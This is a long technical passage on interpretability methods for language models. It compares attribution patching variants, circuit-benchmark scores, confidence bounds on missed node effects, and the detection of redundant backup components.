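In the example, X has a relative cost of 6.7 and Y has one of 24. X scores better despite its false negative because a perfect search would need far fewer passes than Y's 41. The same thing happens on longer lists. If AtP and AtP* both ranked the top 1,000 neurons perfectly, their relative costs would be 1.6 and 4.2, although AtP would take 1,004 passes to find all 1,000 and AtP* would take 1,041. Kramár and colleagues advise looking at the full cost curves as well, since a researcher may care about a different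 range of K.

### The comparison on Pythia

The comparison used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. It ranked neurons and attention nodes separately because their effects differ in size.

| Prompts | Nodes ranked | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city (Barcelona, Beijing) | Neurons | 1 |
| Completing a name | Attention nodes | 1 |
| Two unrelated snippets of text | Both, separately | 1 |
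| Completing a name, with six names | Attention nodes | 120 |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | Neurons | 100 |

In the clean prompt of the single name pair, Michael and Jessica went to the bar and Michael gave a drink to someone, so the next token should be "Jessica". In the noise prompt, Ashley gave the drink and the target is "Michael". The clean prompt has 15 input tokens, which gives 86,400 attention nodes in Pythia-12B. The "a" or "an" prompts combine ten objects that take "a" with ten that take "an". Each prompt begins with one worked example of each article, because the small models did badly without them.

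For a single prompt pair, the baseline is brute force, which patches the nodes in random order. On the Barcelona prompt, this would take an average of 2.6 million passes to reach the most important neuron and 4.7 million to reach all of the top ten. The other methods are Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling, which patch many nodes at once, and the gradient methods AtP, AtP with the QK fix, and AtP*. For the distributions of prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues left out Blocks and Hierarchical, which need more compute as the number of pairs grows, and replaced brute force with the Iterative method.

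Kramár and colleagues' cost charts show that methods that patch many nodes at once beat brute force, AtP beat all of these by a significant margin, and AtP* improved further on AtP. The comparison favored the multi-node patching methods, because Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes, hierarchy depths and sampling settings and kept the ones with the lowest relative cost. A researcher couldn't tune a real search this way, because calculating the relative cost requires knowing the true effects. AtP and AtP* have no such settings to tune.

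These compute figures are for finding all of the top K nodes, so a single false negative can determine the result. In the earlier example, X needs only 8 passes instead of 304 to find any four of the five nodes, because it can skip the node at position 300. Kramár and colleagues also measured the compute needed to find 90 per cent of the top nodes, on the city and name pairs in Pythia-12B, and found that the nodes AtP* had missed were a small minority. Someone who can do without a few of the top 100 nodes can therefore stop much sooner.

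The benefit of GradDrop also depends on those last few nodes. It adds about 37 forward passes in Pythia-12B, so it reduces the total passes needed to find the top K only if it moves the lowest-ranked of those nodes up by more than 37 places. The QK fix adds less than two passes, so a gain of two places is enough to make up for them. On the single city and name pairs, AtP* had a higher relative cost than AtP with the QK fix because of GradDrop's upfront passes, but the full curves showed that GradDrop still helped to avoid false negatives.

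The unrelated snippets were a harder test, because a city swap may affect only a small and fairly simple part of the model, where a linear approximation is more likely to work. AtP and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on the snippets. Kramár and colleagues tried only one such pair, and they treat the result as tentative evidence that the methods' success doesn't depend on a carefully matched noise prompt.

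For a distribution of prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues divide the compute for every method by the number of pairs. This makes Subsampling more competitive, because each of its runs uses only one pair. On a single pair, 10,000 Subsampling runs take as much compute as verifying 10,000 nodes, but on the 120 name pairs they take only as much as verifying 83. AtP still performed well on both distributions, especially with the QK fix. GradDrop helped less than it did on single pairs.

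Kramár and colleagues ran two further checks on the name prompts in Pythia-12B. AtP* also ranked nodes well with other metrics, including the logit difference, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the choice of metric. But it did notably worse when they defined the true effects by denoising (putting clean activations into the noise run), and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. A researcher who wants to know which nodes restore a behaviour can't assume that these results apply.

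### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on the size of the nodes and the number of prompt pairs. The table brings together the recommendations of Kramár and colleagues:

| Nodes | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | AtP* | AtP |
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP* | AtP with the QK fix |
| Whole layers, where exhaustive patching is affordable | Patch every node | Patch every node |
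| Whole layers, where it is too slow | Blocks | Subsampling |

The choice also depends on how serious it would be to miss a node. If it would be serious, they suggest verifying the top nodes and then running a statistical test for large effects among the rest. If a few misses are acceptable, verification alone is enough. Someone who can also accept false positives may be able to use the AtP ranking without patching anything.

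AtP may be unnecessary for features from a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, but most are inactive at any given token and have no effect there. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons, so there are 20 to 50 times fewer features to test than neurons. They were unsure whether features could stay that sparse in the largest models.

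The recommendations for neurons and attention nodes are based on tests of one family of models, none larger than 12 billion parameters, on five sets of prompts. Kramár and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other language models but say they can't rule out different behaviour in frontier models. They didn't test whole layers, so their recommendations for layers are a judgement. AtP's poor recall of the top heads in Gemma-2-2B, described earlier, is another reason to be cautious about applying the recommendations to other models.

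### Ranking methods by the circuits they find

Much of the later research compares methods by the quality of the circuits they produce. The standard test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built to replace the different tests each research group had been using. It covers GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on four kinds of task: completing names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

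The test keeps the clean activations inside a circuit C and patches everything outside it with activations from a second prompt. Let m(C) be the resulting logit difference, m(N) the logit difference of the full model, and m(∅) the value with every component patched. The faithfulness of the circuit is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means the circuit alone produces the same logit difference as the full model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that reduce this difference.

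Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and combine the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 3 at every size would have an excellent CPR of 3 and a poor CMD of 2.

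For CPR, the program ranks edges by signed score, which favours edges that help the correct answer. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute score. CPR and CMD can therefore be measured on different circuits, even when the rankings use the same estimates.

They also trained a small model to contain a circuit for the name task. Because they knew the true circuit, they could measure each method's AUROC, which is the chance that the method scores a random edge of the circuit above a random edge outside it. The AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

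| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2, names | CMD, Qwen, names | CMD, Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| AtP on edges (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| AtP on nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
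| AtP on nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Learned masks (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) has two versions. The inputs version moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other, using five steps for the whole model. The activations version moves the activations one layer at a time, using five steps per layer, or 180 in a 36-layer model. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version generally does best, with the activations version and learned masks competitive on CMD. The activations version has a small lead in some columns but requires much more compute. Learned masks needed too much memory for the larger models.

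Exact patching of edges was best on GPT-2 but poor on both Qwen tasks, even though it measures each edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of separate edges may not predict the effect of changing many together. Too few examples would add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so a small sample can't easily explain a value of 0.28.

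A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 invited researchers to improve on these results. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports their scores on hidden test data. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned-mask method. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to select edges.

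| Method | CMD, GPT-2, names | CMD, Qwen, names | CMD, Qwen, multiple choice | CPR, GPT-2, names | CPR, Qwen, names | CPR, Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Mondorf and colleagues did best on CPR, while Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores. The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 tied for the best, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen was 0.57, close to random. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score used. They didn't compare running times, so we can't tell from the shared task which method finds a good circuit with the least compute.

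The selection step matters because edge scores can be unstable. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1 per cent of edge scores in GPT-2 on names and 6.5 per cent in Qwen on multiple choice changed sign between samples. One of their changes drops edges whose scores aren't reliably above or below a threshold. Another reserves a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. A third replaces the usual greedy selection, which builds a circuit backwards from the output, with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. On the public test data, their chosen combinations of these changes improved CMD and CPR in four of six cases each, mostly by small amounts.

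New methods have appeared in 2026, but the ranking remains unsettled. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), an untuned version of the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, did better than Matryoshka Attribution on CMD and worse on CPR, using circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. The paper attributes most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR to overshoot, where the circuit exceeds the full model's performance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as its default and offers "atp-gd", apparently AtP with GradDrop, only as a research option. Neither the benchmark's original comparison nor the shared task's results include AtP*, so they don't show how it ranks on circuits.

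### Why the best circuit may come from worse estimates

A method can produce a faithful circuit even if its estimates of c(n) are wrong, because the faithfulness test patches everything outside the circuit together. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5 and falls to 0 when everything is patched. Node R contributes 1, and the other 4 remains as long as either P or Q keeps its clean activation. Patching P or Q alone changes nothing, so exact patching finds effects of size 0 for P, 0 for Q, and 1 for R.

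A two-node circuit chosen from these exact effects would contain R and an arbitrary node with no effect. Its faithfulness would be 0.2 unless that node happened to be P or Q. A method that wrongly gave P an effect of 4 would choose P and R, giving a faithfulness of 1.

This explanation is consistent with the earlier GIM result, which showed good circuits alongside poor single-node estimates. The inputs version of EAP-IG also changes all the nodes together as it moves the input, which resembles the circuit test more than patching one node.

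Interactions may also explain why integer linear programming helped so little. Nikankin and colleagues used it to find circuits with much higher total edge scores than the greedy method's, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. They attribute this to a gap between the estimated scores and the true importance of the edges. Better estimates might help, but even the exact effects of individual edges don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole circuit.

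The sign of an effect can also reverse a ranking. A head that strongly lowers the correct name's score has a large c(n), so a search for important nodes should find it, but leaving it out of the circuit raises CPR. A method that ranked such heads last could therefore do very well on CPR and miss some of the model's most important nodes.

Circuits made from node scores are also at a disadvantage on MIB, because including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and only 5 matter, an edge method can include just those 5, while a node method has to count all 200 toward the same edge limit. Mueller and colleagues think this likely explains the poor scores of node circuits. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether AtP ranks the nodes correctly.

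The smallest circuits hardly affect the benchmark's scores. When Mueller and colleagues calculate the area, they give 40 per cent of the total weight to the circuit with half of the edges, and 3.4 per cent to all the circuits with up to 2 per cent of the edges combined. A method could recover nothing at those small sizes, match the full model at every larger size, and still get a CMD of 0.03. The random circuits' score of 0.75 in GPT-2 matches what this weighting would give a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model. By contrast, the relative cost of Kramár and colleagues gives the first few nodes the most weight.

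This may help explain why EAP-IG did well on the benchmark but much worse in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). That paper compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges in separate runs, using circuits with the same number of edges. In the four larger models, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG needed substantially more edges to be about as faithful. Circuit size may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks and models also differ from those in MIB. Still, a good MIB score is only weak evidence that a method ranks the first few edges well.

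## Bounding the largest effect that was missed

Researchers computed the cost curves for Pythia after patching every node. When searching a new model, a researcher knows only the effects of the nodes they have patched. After patching the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranks highest, they can't tell whether the millions of others all have negligible effects or include one with a larger effect than any of the 1,024.

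Kramár and colleagues use a diagnostic that gives an upper confidence bound on the effects of the unverified nodes. It patches random sets of nodes and doesn't use gradients, so an error in the AtP* estimates can't make the bound wrong.

The bound can also confirm that a search has found the nodes with the largest effects. Suppose the 100th largest effect among the verified nodes is 0.10, and the upper bound on the effect of every other node is 0.09 at 99 per cent confidence. Then the verified top 100 are the true top 100, with the same confidence. If the bound were 0.30, a missed node could still belong near the top of the list.

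### Testing whether an effect could be large

The researcher first sets aside the K nodes with the highest AtP* estimates, which keep their clean activations throughout. The program then uses Subsampling on the remaining nodes. It patches random sets that include each of these nodes with probability p, and estimates node n's effect, Î(n), by comparing the sets that include n with those that don't.

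Setting aside the top nodes also makes the estimates more precise, because on a single prompt pair the random error in Î(n) grows with the square root of the sum of the other nodes' squared effects. If that sum were 1.37, leaving in one node with an effect of 1.1 would raise it to 2.58 and increase the error by 37 per cent.

For a threshold θ, Kramár and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the node's effect is large, |I(n)| ≥ θ, against the alternative that |I(n)| < θ. Rejecting the null is then evidence that the effect is small. If there are too few runs, the researcher can't reject it, and the node remains a possible false negative. The usual null hypothesis of no effect wouldn't work here, because an effect can fail to reach significance either because it is small or because there were too few runs to detect it.

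Other fields call this equivalence testing. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) applied it to the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect that economists made in 81 articles in top journals. For 37 to 63 per cent of the estimates, the tests could not show that the effect was smaller than a benchmark size.

To test one node, the program needs the number of runs with the node, m₊, and without it, m₋, as well as the standard deviations of the set effects in the two groups, s₊ and s₋. Together they give the standard error of the estimate and Welch's t statistic:

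SE(n) = √(s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋)

t(n) = (θ − |Î(n)|) / SE(n)

The statistic t(n) measures how many standard errors the estimate falls below the threshold θ. The null hypothesis covers every effect of size θ or more, in either direction. Kramár and colleagues test the value closest to the data, which is θ with the same sign as Î(n). If the data are incompatible with that value, they are even less compatible with the rest. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as t(n) if the true effect were that value.

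Welch's version of the t-test allows the two groups to have different standard deviations. It compares t(n) with Student's t distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution because the standard deviations are themselves estimates. The degrees of freedom, ν, determine how heavy the tails are. Writing a for s₊²/m₊ and b for s₋²/m₋,

ν = (a + b)² / (a²/(m₊ − 1) + b²/(m₋ − 1))

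To draw a conclusion about all the unverified nodes together, the researcher tests the combined null hypothesis that at least one of them has an effect of θ or more. Its p-value is the largest of the individual p-values. The program then searches for the upper confidence bound, which is the smallest θ at which this largest p-value is still below the target (0.01 for 99 per cent confidence).

In their main text, Kramár and colleagues correctly describe a search for the lowest such threshold. Their appendix says "largest", which must be a slip. Raising θ lowers every p-value, so there is no largest threshold that passes.

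They find the threshold by binary search, though a direct formula gives the same answer. Since SE(n) and ν don't depend on θ, a node's p-value reaches the target at

U(n) = |Î(n)| + t* × SE(n)

where t* is the 99th percentile of the t distribution for 99 per cent confidence, usually a little above 2.33. The overall bound is the largest U(n) among the unverified nodes. This form also shows which node is responsible for the bound.

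### Why a million tests need no correction

Testing many hypotheses at once usually requires a stricter standard for each. *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics* (2010) gives the example of a clinical trial with several endpoints, where the sponsor declares success if at least one shows a significant effect. With 20 independent endpoints, each tested at the 5 per cent level, a useless drug would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding on at least one. Statisticians call this a union-intersection problem, and it requires a correction for the number of tests.

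The diagnostic is instead an intersection-union test. To certify a threshold, the researcher has to reject the null hypothesis for every node, so each additional test is another chance to fail. According to *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021), most multiple testing follows the union-intersection principle, which may be why the lack of a correction looks suspicious at first.

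The overall bound is the maximum of all the U(n), and it holds with at least the same confidence as each of them. It is at least as high as the U(n) of the unverified node with the largest true effect, so it can be too low only if that node's U(n) is too low. At 99 per cent confidence, this happens at most 1 per cent of the time, however many nodes there are. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because all the nodes share the same runs.

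The individual values of U(n) don't have this joint guarantee. For a node with a sizeable effect, U(n) has about a 1 per cent chance of being too low, so we'd expect one failure among 100 such nodes. Publishing a separate bound for each node would require a correction.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents an algorithm that repeatedly deletes random examples from a dataset, rebuilds the circuit each time, and certifies for each component whether its place in or out of the circuit is stable. Because the algorithm makes a separate decision about each component, it has to control the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one of these decisions is wrong.

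### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a million nodes remain after the top K are set aside, and the program makes 10,000 runs on one prompt pair with p = 0.03. Each node is then in about 300 sets and absent from about 9,700. If the set effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, the standard error is

√(0.04/300 + 0.04/9,700) = 0.0117

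There are about 318 degrees of freedom, so t* is 2.34. For a node with an observed difference of 0.02, U(n) is 0.02 + 2.34 × 0.0117, or about 0.047. An ordinary test of the same node would find no significant effect, but the reversed test shows how large the effect could still be:

| Threshold θ | t(n) | p-value | Conclusion at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.20 | The effect could be this large |
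| 0.04 | 1.71 | 0.04 | The effect could be this large |
| 0.05 | 2.56 | 0.005 | The effect is smaller |

The bound for all the nodes is higher, because it depends on the node with the largest U(n). Suppose each of the million nodes has a true effect of 0.0012 with a random sign, which is enough to produce the standard deviation of 0.2. Among a million estimates, at least one will typically be about five standard errors from zero by chance, at 0.059. Adding 2.34 standard errors to that estimate gives an overall bound of about 0.086. This is roughly 70 times the largest true effect, even though every assumption of the test holds.

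The bound still grows slowly with the number of nodes, because the largest of many random errors grows with their number. With the same standard deviation, the bound would be about 0.067 for 1,000 nodes and 0.10 for a billion. A higher confidence level doesn't raise the bound much either. For a million nodes, it is 0.074 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.095 at 99.9 per cent.

Lowering the bound takes many more runs, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number:

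| Runs | Standard error | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.0234 | about 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0117 | about 0.086 |
| 40,000 | 0.0059 | about 0.043 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | about 0.010 |

Halving the bound takes four times as many runs. The last row uses as many forward passes as patching every node separately, which would give the exact effects. The diagnostic is therefore worthwhile on a single prompt pair only if the effects of interest are many times larger than the typical effect of the remaining nodes. Here it can rule out a missed effect of 0.1 with a hundredth of the compute of an exhaustive search, but it can't efficiently rule out one of 0.01.

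The bound also depends on the standard deviation, which the published pseudocode for Subsampling appears to compute incorrectly. It omits the count in front of the squared mean, so it returns √(s² + mean²) instead of s. If the sets had a mean effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the program would report a standard deviation of 0.54, and the overall bound would be about 0.13 instead of 0.086. If Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments with the same formula, their bounds are still valid but higher than necessary, which wastes runs.

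### The bounds for Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues applied the diagnostic to nodes in Pythia-12B outside the top 1,024 in the AtP* ranking. They plotted how the bounds at 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent confidence changed with the number of runs. Because they had also patched every node individually, they could compare the bounds with the true effects.

In one of the two main examples, a single prompt pair, AtP* had missed a node with a fairly large effect, and the bound reached the size of that effect reasonably early. In the other, a distribution of prompt pairs, AtP* had missed no node with a large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs.

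A bound that levels off is therefore useful too. In the invented example, suppose one of the million nodes had an effect of 0.3. The bound would be about 0.33 after 10,000 runs and 0.31 after 40,000, and further runs would hardly lower it. That node would determine the bound each time, and its estimated effect would be about 25 standard errors from zero after 10,000 runs. One more forward pass would measure its effect exactly.

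After verifying such a node, the researcher should compute the bound for the remaining nodes from fresh runs. Suppose ten unverified nodes have effects above 0.1. The original procedure can falsely certify a bound of 0.1 only if U(n) is 0.1 or less for all ten. But if the researcher verifies every node whose U(n) is above 0.1 and certifies the rest from the same runs, the bound is false if U(n) is 0.1 or less for even one of the ten. At 99 per cent confidence for each node, the chance of this could be as high as 10 per cent. *Certified Circuits* takes a similar precaution by making a preliminary decision about each component from one set of samples and testing it on a fresh set.

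Each point on the curves of Kramár and colleagues is valid only if the number of runs was chosen in advance. A researcher who keeps adding runs and stops once the bound looks low enough has had several chances to get a misleadingly low value, so the true confidence is below the stated level. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand or using a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

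The diagnostic takes much less compute per prompt pair on a distribution than on a single pair. Verifying 1,024 nodes on all 120 pairs of the name-completion task takes 122,880 forward passes. Since each Subsampling run uses one pair, 10,000 runs add 8 per cent to that total. On a single pair, the same 10,000 runs take almost ten times as much compute as the verification. Differences between the prompt pairs make the set effects more variable, so an equally tight bound may need more runs on the distribution. However, the number of runs doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

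### Could a random sample of single nodes do the same job?

A simpler check would be to patch randomly chosen unverified nodes one at a time. This doesn't assume that effects are additive or that the data are normally distributed, but it leaves most nodes unmeasured. Suppose a researcher patches 10,000 of the million nodes and finds no effect above 0.086. If a fraction f of all the nodes had larger effects, the chance of missing every one would be about (1 − f)^10,000. This falls to 1 per cent when f is 0.00046, so the researcher could be 99 per cent confident that no more than about 460 nodes have larger effects.

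Patching random sets of nodes avoids this gap because every node appears in about 300 of the 10,000 runs. But the result then depends on separating one node's effect from the effects of the thousands of other nodes patched in the same run.

The difference between typical and extreme values also matters for other guarantees about interpretability methods. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) derives the number of prompts needed for a high-confidence bound on a percentile of a circuit's error, such as the 99th. The error is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. A bound on the 99th percentile allows one prompt in a hundred to have a larger error. A similar bound on the effects of a million nodes would allow 10,000 of them to have larger effects, which is far too many for a search for the top ten.

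No other group seems to have published results using the Subsampling diagnostic. Zhang and colleagues compare their own method with AtP*'s estimates, but their guarantees concern average error. With 64 exact measurements, the median error they use as a correction has at least a 98.8 per cent probability of lying between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors. This helps correct the estimate for a typical node but does not bound the worst error. The evidence that the diagnostic works therefore comes only from Pythia-12B and the few sets of prompts that Kramár and colleagues tested.

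### When the confidence level can be wrong

Welch's test assumes that the set effects are approximately normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues report that this tended to be true when they inspected the data. It should also be true for a single prompt pair if node effects are additive, because a set's effect is then the sum of many independent contributions, none of them dominant once the top nodes are set aside. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the runs, may be more reliable but would need more compute.

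Even with many nodes, the normal approximation has to be accurate only to about 2.3 standard errors into the tail, because the bound fails only if the estimate for the node with the largest effect is too low by that much. If the estimates for the other nodes are more extreme than a normal distribution would produce, the bound is higher and therefore safer. The approximation is most doubtful when a few runs have far larger effects than the rest, since the 300 runs with a particular node may include none of them.

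Interactions are a more serious problem because they bias Î(n) by p times the sum of the node's interactions, and more runs do not reduce this bias. If the interactions have the opposite sign to the node's own effect, the diagnostic can give a bound below the true effect, and the stated confidence level does not account for this bias.

Zhang and Nanda measured how far the effects of patching whole MLP layers in GPT-2 XL depart from additivity on factual prompts. They patched several adjacent layers together at the last token of the subject and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. In three comparisons, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak summed effect, whereas additive effects would give a ratio of 1. Single neurons may interact less strongly than whole layers, but each run of the diagnostic patches tens of thousands of neurons.

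A researcher can check for this bias by repeating the diagnostic with a smaller p, which reduces the bias but hardly changes the random error on a single prompt pair. If a node's estimate changes by much more than its random error when p falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the additivity assumption fails for that node. Kramár and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the bound.

### Effects that cancel across prompts

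On a distribution of prompt pairs, a node can also escape the bound when effects are perfectly additive, because Subsampling averages signed effects. To measure how far a node's effects cancel, Kramár and colleagues define its cancellation ratio as

1 − |Σ I(n; x)| / Σ |I(n; x)|

where I(n; x) is the node's effect on the prompt pair x and both sums run over all the pairs. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely. Three invented nodes with effects of the same size on each of 120 pairs show the difference:

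| Effects on the 120 pairs | Size of the signed average | Average size | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 on all | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| +0.3 on 90 and −0.3 on 30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| +0.3 on 60 and −0.3 on 60 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

A bound of 0.086 would rule out the first two nodes but not the third.

Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio on the name-completion task for several model sizes, grouping nodes by the total size of their effects. They say that effects often cancel across the distribution. The diagnostic bounds the absolute value of the average effect, but they measured effects by the average of the absolute values. A node can therefore satisfy the bound and still have a large effect on every pair if its positive and negative effects cancel.

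A researcher could rule out such nodes by computing a separate bound for each prompt pair, but at 10,000 runs per pair, the 120 pairs would take 1.2 million runs, compared with 10,000 when sampling across the distribution. Dividing the original 10,000 runs among the pairs would leave about 83 per pair, and with p = 0.03 each node would be patched in only two or three of those. The researcher could instead group the prompts, for example by which name is correct, and bound each group separately. This takes fewer runs than bounding every pair, but it works only if a node's effects have mostly the same sign within each group.

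## Important nodes that single-node effects do not reveal

A researcher could measure c(n) exactly for every node and still miss nodes that matter, because c(n) is the effect of patching one node while all the others keep working. In the earlier example, the behaviour survives as long as node P or node Q keeps its clean activation, so ranking nodes by their exact c(n) puts both at the bottom. If patching both raises the metric by 1, an upper bound of 0.01 on every single-node effect would still be correct, but it would not limit how large the effect of patching the pair could be.

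### Redundancy, masking and the choice of p

Subsampling picks up part of the joint effect, because a random set that contains P also contains Q with probability p. The expected estimate for each node is therefore p. An estimate of 0.03 is easy to overlook, since in the earlier calculation with a million nodes and 10,000 runs, about 10,000 other nodes would get larger estimates by chance. With three interchangeable nodes instead of two, the expected estimate falls to p², or 0.0009 at p = 0.03.

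Interactions can also mask a node that has an effect of its own. Suppose a behaviour needs every node in a chain of 51. Patching any one of them changes the metric by 0.1, and patching more of them has no further effect. If each random set includes each node with probability p = 0.03, only 0.97^50, or 22 per cent, of the sets that contain a given node N include none of the other 50. The expected estimate for N is therefore 0.022 instead of 0.1.

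That is low enough to make the confidence bound wrong. The bound in the million-node calculation was about 0.086, below N's true effect.

| Probability p | Expected estimate for P or Q | Expected estimate for N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.061 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Patching the node alone | 0 | 0.1 |

No single value of p works both for bounding c(n) and for detecting redundancy. A small p suits the bound, as long as there are enough runs for each node to appear in many sets. A large p reveals redundancy, but it also patches so much of the model that the behaviour may disappear regardless of P and Q.

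Repeating Subsampling with a different p, the earlier check for interactions, can also help distinguish redundancy from masking. An estimate that grows in proportion to p suggests redundancy, and one that shrinks as p rises suggests masking. Testing every pair of neuron nodes directly is infeasible, since the 5.16 million of them on the Barcelona prompt form about 13 trillion pairs.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

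Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this kind of redundancy in the first detailed study of the name-completion circuit, *Interpretability in the Wild*. They identified three heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. They knocked out all three at once by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout "backup name movers".

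The MLPs after the first layer were redundant too. The model still did the task well with any one of them removed, but couldn't do it at all with all of them removed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured the change in each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token.

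"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of compensation after the output of one attention layer was replaced. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Such a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would therefore have a total effect of only about 0.3.

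Compensation is a problem for verification as well as for screening. Even if GradDrop gives a compensated node a high estimate, the exact patch measures the node's effect after compensation, so a researcher may discard it as a false positive. McGrath and colleagues studied only whole layers, so their results don't show how often single neurons have backups.

### Looking for backups after removing the primary nodes

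The hardest important nodes to find are backups that do nothing until another node fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-node effect as an irrelevant node, so no score based only on those three quantities can distinguish the two.

Their method, CoAx, starts from a set S of primary nodes that the researcher already knows. It measures the effect of removing each other node u twice, and ranks the nodes by the difference:

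growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

If S contains only P, the effect of Q grows from 0 to 1. The effect does not change for an irrelevant node or for one that is equally important in both conditions.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the name-completion task. They used the three name movers as S, and the nodes to find were the eight backups among the other 141 heads. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

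| Method | AUROC for the backup heads |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| AtP | 0.650 |
| AtP with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

CoAx needs two forward passes per candidate on each prompt, which is too many for millions of neurons. A faster version may be possible, because comparing AtP* estimates with and without the name movers scored 0.938.

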